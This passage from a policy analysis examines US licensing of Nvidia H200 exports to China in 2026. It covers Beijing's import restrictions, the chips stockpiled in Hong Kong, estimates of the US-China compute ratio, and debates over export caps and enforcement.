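Beijing allowed in far fewer H200s. None had reached China as of April, according to Feith. In July, Chinese officials told companies they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training models, and that they should use Chinese chips first for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report in The Information that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small numbers had entered through intermediaries.

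On 17 November Kress, who was running Nvidia after Huang's resignation the week before, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping China licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. She said Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October but gave no reason for stopping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Harvey Jones, Nvidia's newly appointed chair, said national security concerns were causing major changes in the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Huang was back in charge by early December, but Nanos and colleagues expected no return to the earlier status quo.

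At the $27,000 price that Nvidia reportedly offered Chinese customers, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. That is more than twice the roughly 40,000 that Grunewald estimates had entered mainland China by November. The rest may have been in transit or among the chips in Hong Kong.

| Measure | H200s |
|---|---|
| IFP's highest scenario for unrestricted sales | about 5.5 million |
| Chinese orders reported by January 2026 | more than 2 million |
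| Legal ceiling, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan | up to 2 million |
| Legal ceiling, according to IFP | about 1 million |
| Legal ceiling, according to CNAS | about 890,000 |
| Ten approved customers at 75,000 each | 750,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Possible Chinese approvals, July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| Nvidia's sales to China, quarter to October 2026 | about 89,000 |
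| Entered mainland China by November 2026 | about 40,000 |

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the sales Kress reported. Nvidia may have sold some of them in earlier quarters, or moved chips to Hong Kong before customers had paid for them. The second explanation would be consistent with the 700,000 H200s it reportedly had in stock in late 2025. Either way, the chips were not running in Chinese data centres. By early December 2026, legal deliveries to the mainland probably totalled between 40,000 and 90,000 chips.

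### What the deliveries say about the models

An H200 counts as one H100e, so those deliveries added 3% to 8% to the roughly 1.2 million H100e Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. The last section calculated a ratio of new American to new Chinese compute of about 13 to 1. Including those deliveries would lower it to no less than 12 to 1, while one million H200s would have lowered it to about 7 to 1. If smuggling continued at anything like the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, it probably brought in several times as much compute as the legal trade.

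IFP was wrong about how many chips would be exported. It considered Chinese companies' demand, their funds and possible subsidies from Beijing, but not a scenario in which Beijing turned most of the chips away. This error doesn't refute IFP's formula, which only calculates the ratio for a given number of exported chips.

Prices suggest that IFP was right about what companies wanted. By the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server's other parts. Chinese companies were also trying to buy American chips that needed no special approval from Washington. AsiaOne cites a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 chips, at a total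 list price above $35 billion.

Those orders could matter more than the H200. If an RTX Pro 5500 is about as fast as the H20, which Nvidia also designed to fit under the limits, 3 million of them would add 450,000 H100e, at least five times the compute of the H200s delivered. But Beijing stopped companies from buying a similar chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, in 2025, and, as with the H200, orders may not lead to deliveries.

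Nvidia's forecasts were no more accurate. Its H20 sales in late 2025 were at most 2.5% of what it had said might be possible. In August 2026 Nvidia told investors to assume no revenue from data-centre chips in China in the coming quarter, but it then sold $2.4 billion worth there. Forecasting this trade requires predicting the decisions of both the US and Chinese governments, because either can stop it.

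### Would more sales slow China's own chip industry?

John Villasenor, who wrote the Brookings commentary, argues that export bans will eventually weaken American leadership. He says that the harder it is for China to get American chips, the more it will invest in making its own, and that a ban also gives Huawei customers that Nvidia would otherwise have served. He would let American companies sell China "highly capable (though not the most capable)" chips to reduce its incentive to develop its own. Huang makes a similar case, saying in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". He had earlier put the market's value to Nvidia at about $50 billion a year.

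Villasenor is also concerned about other countries. Huawei sells phones, network equipment and other devices across much of Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its AI chips came close to American ones, companies there might prefer to build data centres that work with the Huawei equipment they already own.

IFP, the Council on Foreign Relations, CNAS and Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, oppose large chip sales to China. They argue that memory and equipment, rather than demand, limit Chinese chip output, so an imported H200 would add to China's total computing power instead of replacing a Chinese chip.

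Both arguments could be right over different periods. If a customer can't get an H200, Huawei can't make more chips this year in response, but the lost sale could encourage investment that raises its output in 2029. H200 sales would add nothing to China's compute in the long run only if each chip sold eventually prevented Chinese factories from making about two of Huawei's Ascend 950s. That would be a very large effect, though it is a little more plausible if the imports come early and discourage the building of a memory factory that would have run for a decade.

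One test of which side is right is whether Chinese chipmakers struggle to find customers. They didn't in 2026, when Huawei couldn't meet demand even after raising its prices. More H200s in China would hardly have left Huawei with unsold chips. They might even have freed some of its Ascend chips for export, the outcome that worries Villasenor. On near-term output, the evidence clearly favours the opponents of sales.

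The price rise also offers some support for Villasenor's argument, since it gave Huawei more money to invest. CXMT's rush into advanced memory similarly suggests that shortages push Chinese companies to move faster. But CXMT's opportunity comes mainly from the US ban on selling advanced memory to China, and lifting the limits on finished Nvidia chips would leave that ban in place.

A better test would be whether Chinese investment slows when American chips become available and speeds up when they become unavailable. US policy changed often enough in 2025 to allow this comparison. Huawei did not slow down after Washington approved H200 exports, and even brought forward its next Ascend chip. This is weak evidence, however, because Beijing kept most of the H200s out and Huawei never had to compete with them.

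Beijing's behaviour is more informative. If Chinese leaders thought that American chips would lull the country into dependence, it would make sense to keep those chips out of the markets where Huawei needs customers and allow them where Chinese chips are weakest. The July guidance did almost exactly that, with H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference. Villasenor's mechanism works only if imports take business from Huawei, and Beijing can prevent that by choosing how many chips to admit and for what purpose.

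Supporters of sales can fairly reply that Chinese officials may distrust American supply because of the restrictions since 2022, and that China might have bought freely without them. If so, the restrictions have already made China less willing to depend on American chips, and a year or two of permitted sales wouldn't reverse that. Testing this explanation would take a long period of reliable access, which neither government seems willing to offer.

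Chinese commentators expect the latest halt to help domestic chipmakers. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Tao that companies planning to run models on H200s would have to revise their plans, and that a long interruption could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Another analyst, Chen Jing, said that Ascend and Cambricon processors could already handle many inference tasks. Both comments appeared in state media, which has reason to play down the loss. Factories are also already selling everything they make, so a stronger preference for Chinese chips wouldn't increase the supply while that remains true.

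Leading Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia even without legal sales, because they train on chips they bought earlier, rent abroad or obtain in other ways. Blocking those routes might do more to push them toward Huawei than blocking the H200 did. By Villasenor's reasoning, that would be a drawback of strict enforcement, even though smuggled and rented chips give the US government no influence over which supplier their users choose.

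The commercial argument for exports looks weaker than it did in 2025. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier, and licensed sales to China made up about 2% of it. Nvidia would still welcome more Chinese sales, but it evidently didn't need them in order to grow.

Part of the disagreement is about timing, and chip sales can't resolve it. Rhodium Group connects it to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and others who favour tight controls think this could soon give the leading country a decisive advantage. If so, the chips China gets in 2027 would matter much more than its factories in 2032. Huang and his allies expect AI development to continue more normally, which would make China's long-term industrial strength more important. Someone could therefore accept every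 production estimate from IFP and still agree with Huang.

### Tying sales to the compute ratio

Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that the Trump administration wants to sell chips to China and propose a compromise meant to preserve most of the US lead. It has two parts, one for quality and one for quantity.

Phillips-Robins and Tan would judge the quality of exported chips against Chinese chips rather than the best American ones. They would allow only chips that match the best ones China makes in commercial quantities, so that Beijing couldn't raise the limit by showing a prototype. The administration defended the H200 as a generation behind Blackwell, but the H200 still beats Huawei's Ascend 910C in both speed and memory bandwidth. The chips that count as "18 months behind" also get better every year as Nvidia improves, whether or not Huawei does.

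On quantity, they would allow sales until the total US lead fell to a target of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1, a looser limit than Moolenaar's 10 to 1. They estimate that the lead was between 9 and 12 to 1 in April 2026.

Such a rule would have to define the ratio, and its effect could depend entirely on that definition. The table applies the proposed targets to Pilz and Khan's totals for the end of 2026, assuming that sales to China take no chips from American buyers.

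| How the government counts chips | US lead | Sales allowed at 9 to 1 | Sales allowed at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the country they are in | 11 to 1 | about 750,000 H100e | about 1.2 million H100e |
| By the country whose companies use them | 8.1 to 1 | none | about 60,000 H100e |

Moolenaar's limit would permit some sales if computing power were counted by where it is located, but none if it were counted by who uses it. Companies would lobby over which method to use, and each side could cite a defensible estimate.

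Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge that the government would struggle to measure China's total, because estimates of Huawei's output and of smuggling vary widely. Moolenaar wanted intelligence agencies to calculate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that the agencies aren't set up for this kind of commercial analysis, and that one wrong number could lead officials to approve or block a whole year of orders. Because chips last for years, China would still benefit from a mistake long after officials had corrected it. They suggest that the government decide in advance which mistake would be worse, then choose a higher target ratio if it worries more about Chinese progress or a lower one if it worries more about lost sales.

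A limit on total compute still has an advantage over a fixed speed limit. The H20 complied with the speed limit, so the rules didn't cap how many China could buy, but a limit on total compute would have counted those chips. In 2026, however, even a well-designed American cap would have changed little, because Beijing's limit was lower than any Washington was considering.

### US policy in December 2026

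In early December the US government still had a policy of licensing H200s, but Nvidia was no longer using it. The Commerce Department's November rule had restricted the renting of chips abroad. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed that rule. On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. The department had earlier paused its investigation of Megaspeed, reportedly after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials.

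Further limits looked likely. According to Tao, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, and that next-generation chips would face stricter sales procedures. Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, expected both parties to support chip legislation in the next Congress. China's Commerce Ministry had already objected to the November rule as interference in normal trade.

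Washington could move toward either of Rhodium Group's two scenarios. It could make a deal with Beijing and use licences under the November rule to approve rentals through large American cloud companies, or it could choose strict enforcement, which Rhodium Group estimates would raise the US lead in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1.

Cancelling the H200 licences would probably contribute little to that doubling unless Beijing changes its import policy. Smuggled and rented chips supply far more of China's compute than licensed H200s do, and Rhodium Group considers controls on both necessary in either scenario. A deal would give Washington little bargaining power if Chinese companies could get the same chips from smugglers or an unregulated cloud provider.

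Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two. Fear of Chinese retaliation discourages strict enforcement, and the influence of technology executives in the White House rises and falls. Meanwhile, Beijing would keep building its own industry. The US could end up without the revenue and leverage that Huang wants from sales or the full lead that his critics want from controls.

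China's compute could still grow quickly. If Beijing admitted all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong and the US didn't prevent it, China would gain half as much compute as its own factories were likely to produce in 2026. In the last section's calculation of total compute, which includes smuggled and rented chips, the US lead would fall from about 7.6:1 to 6.6:1.
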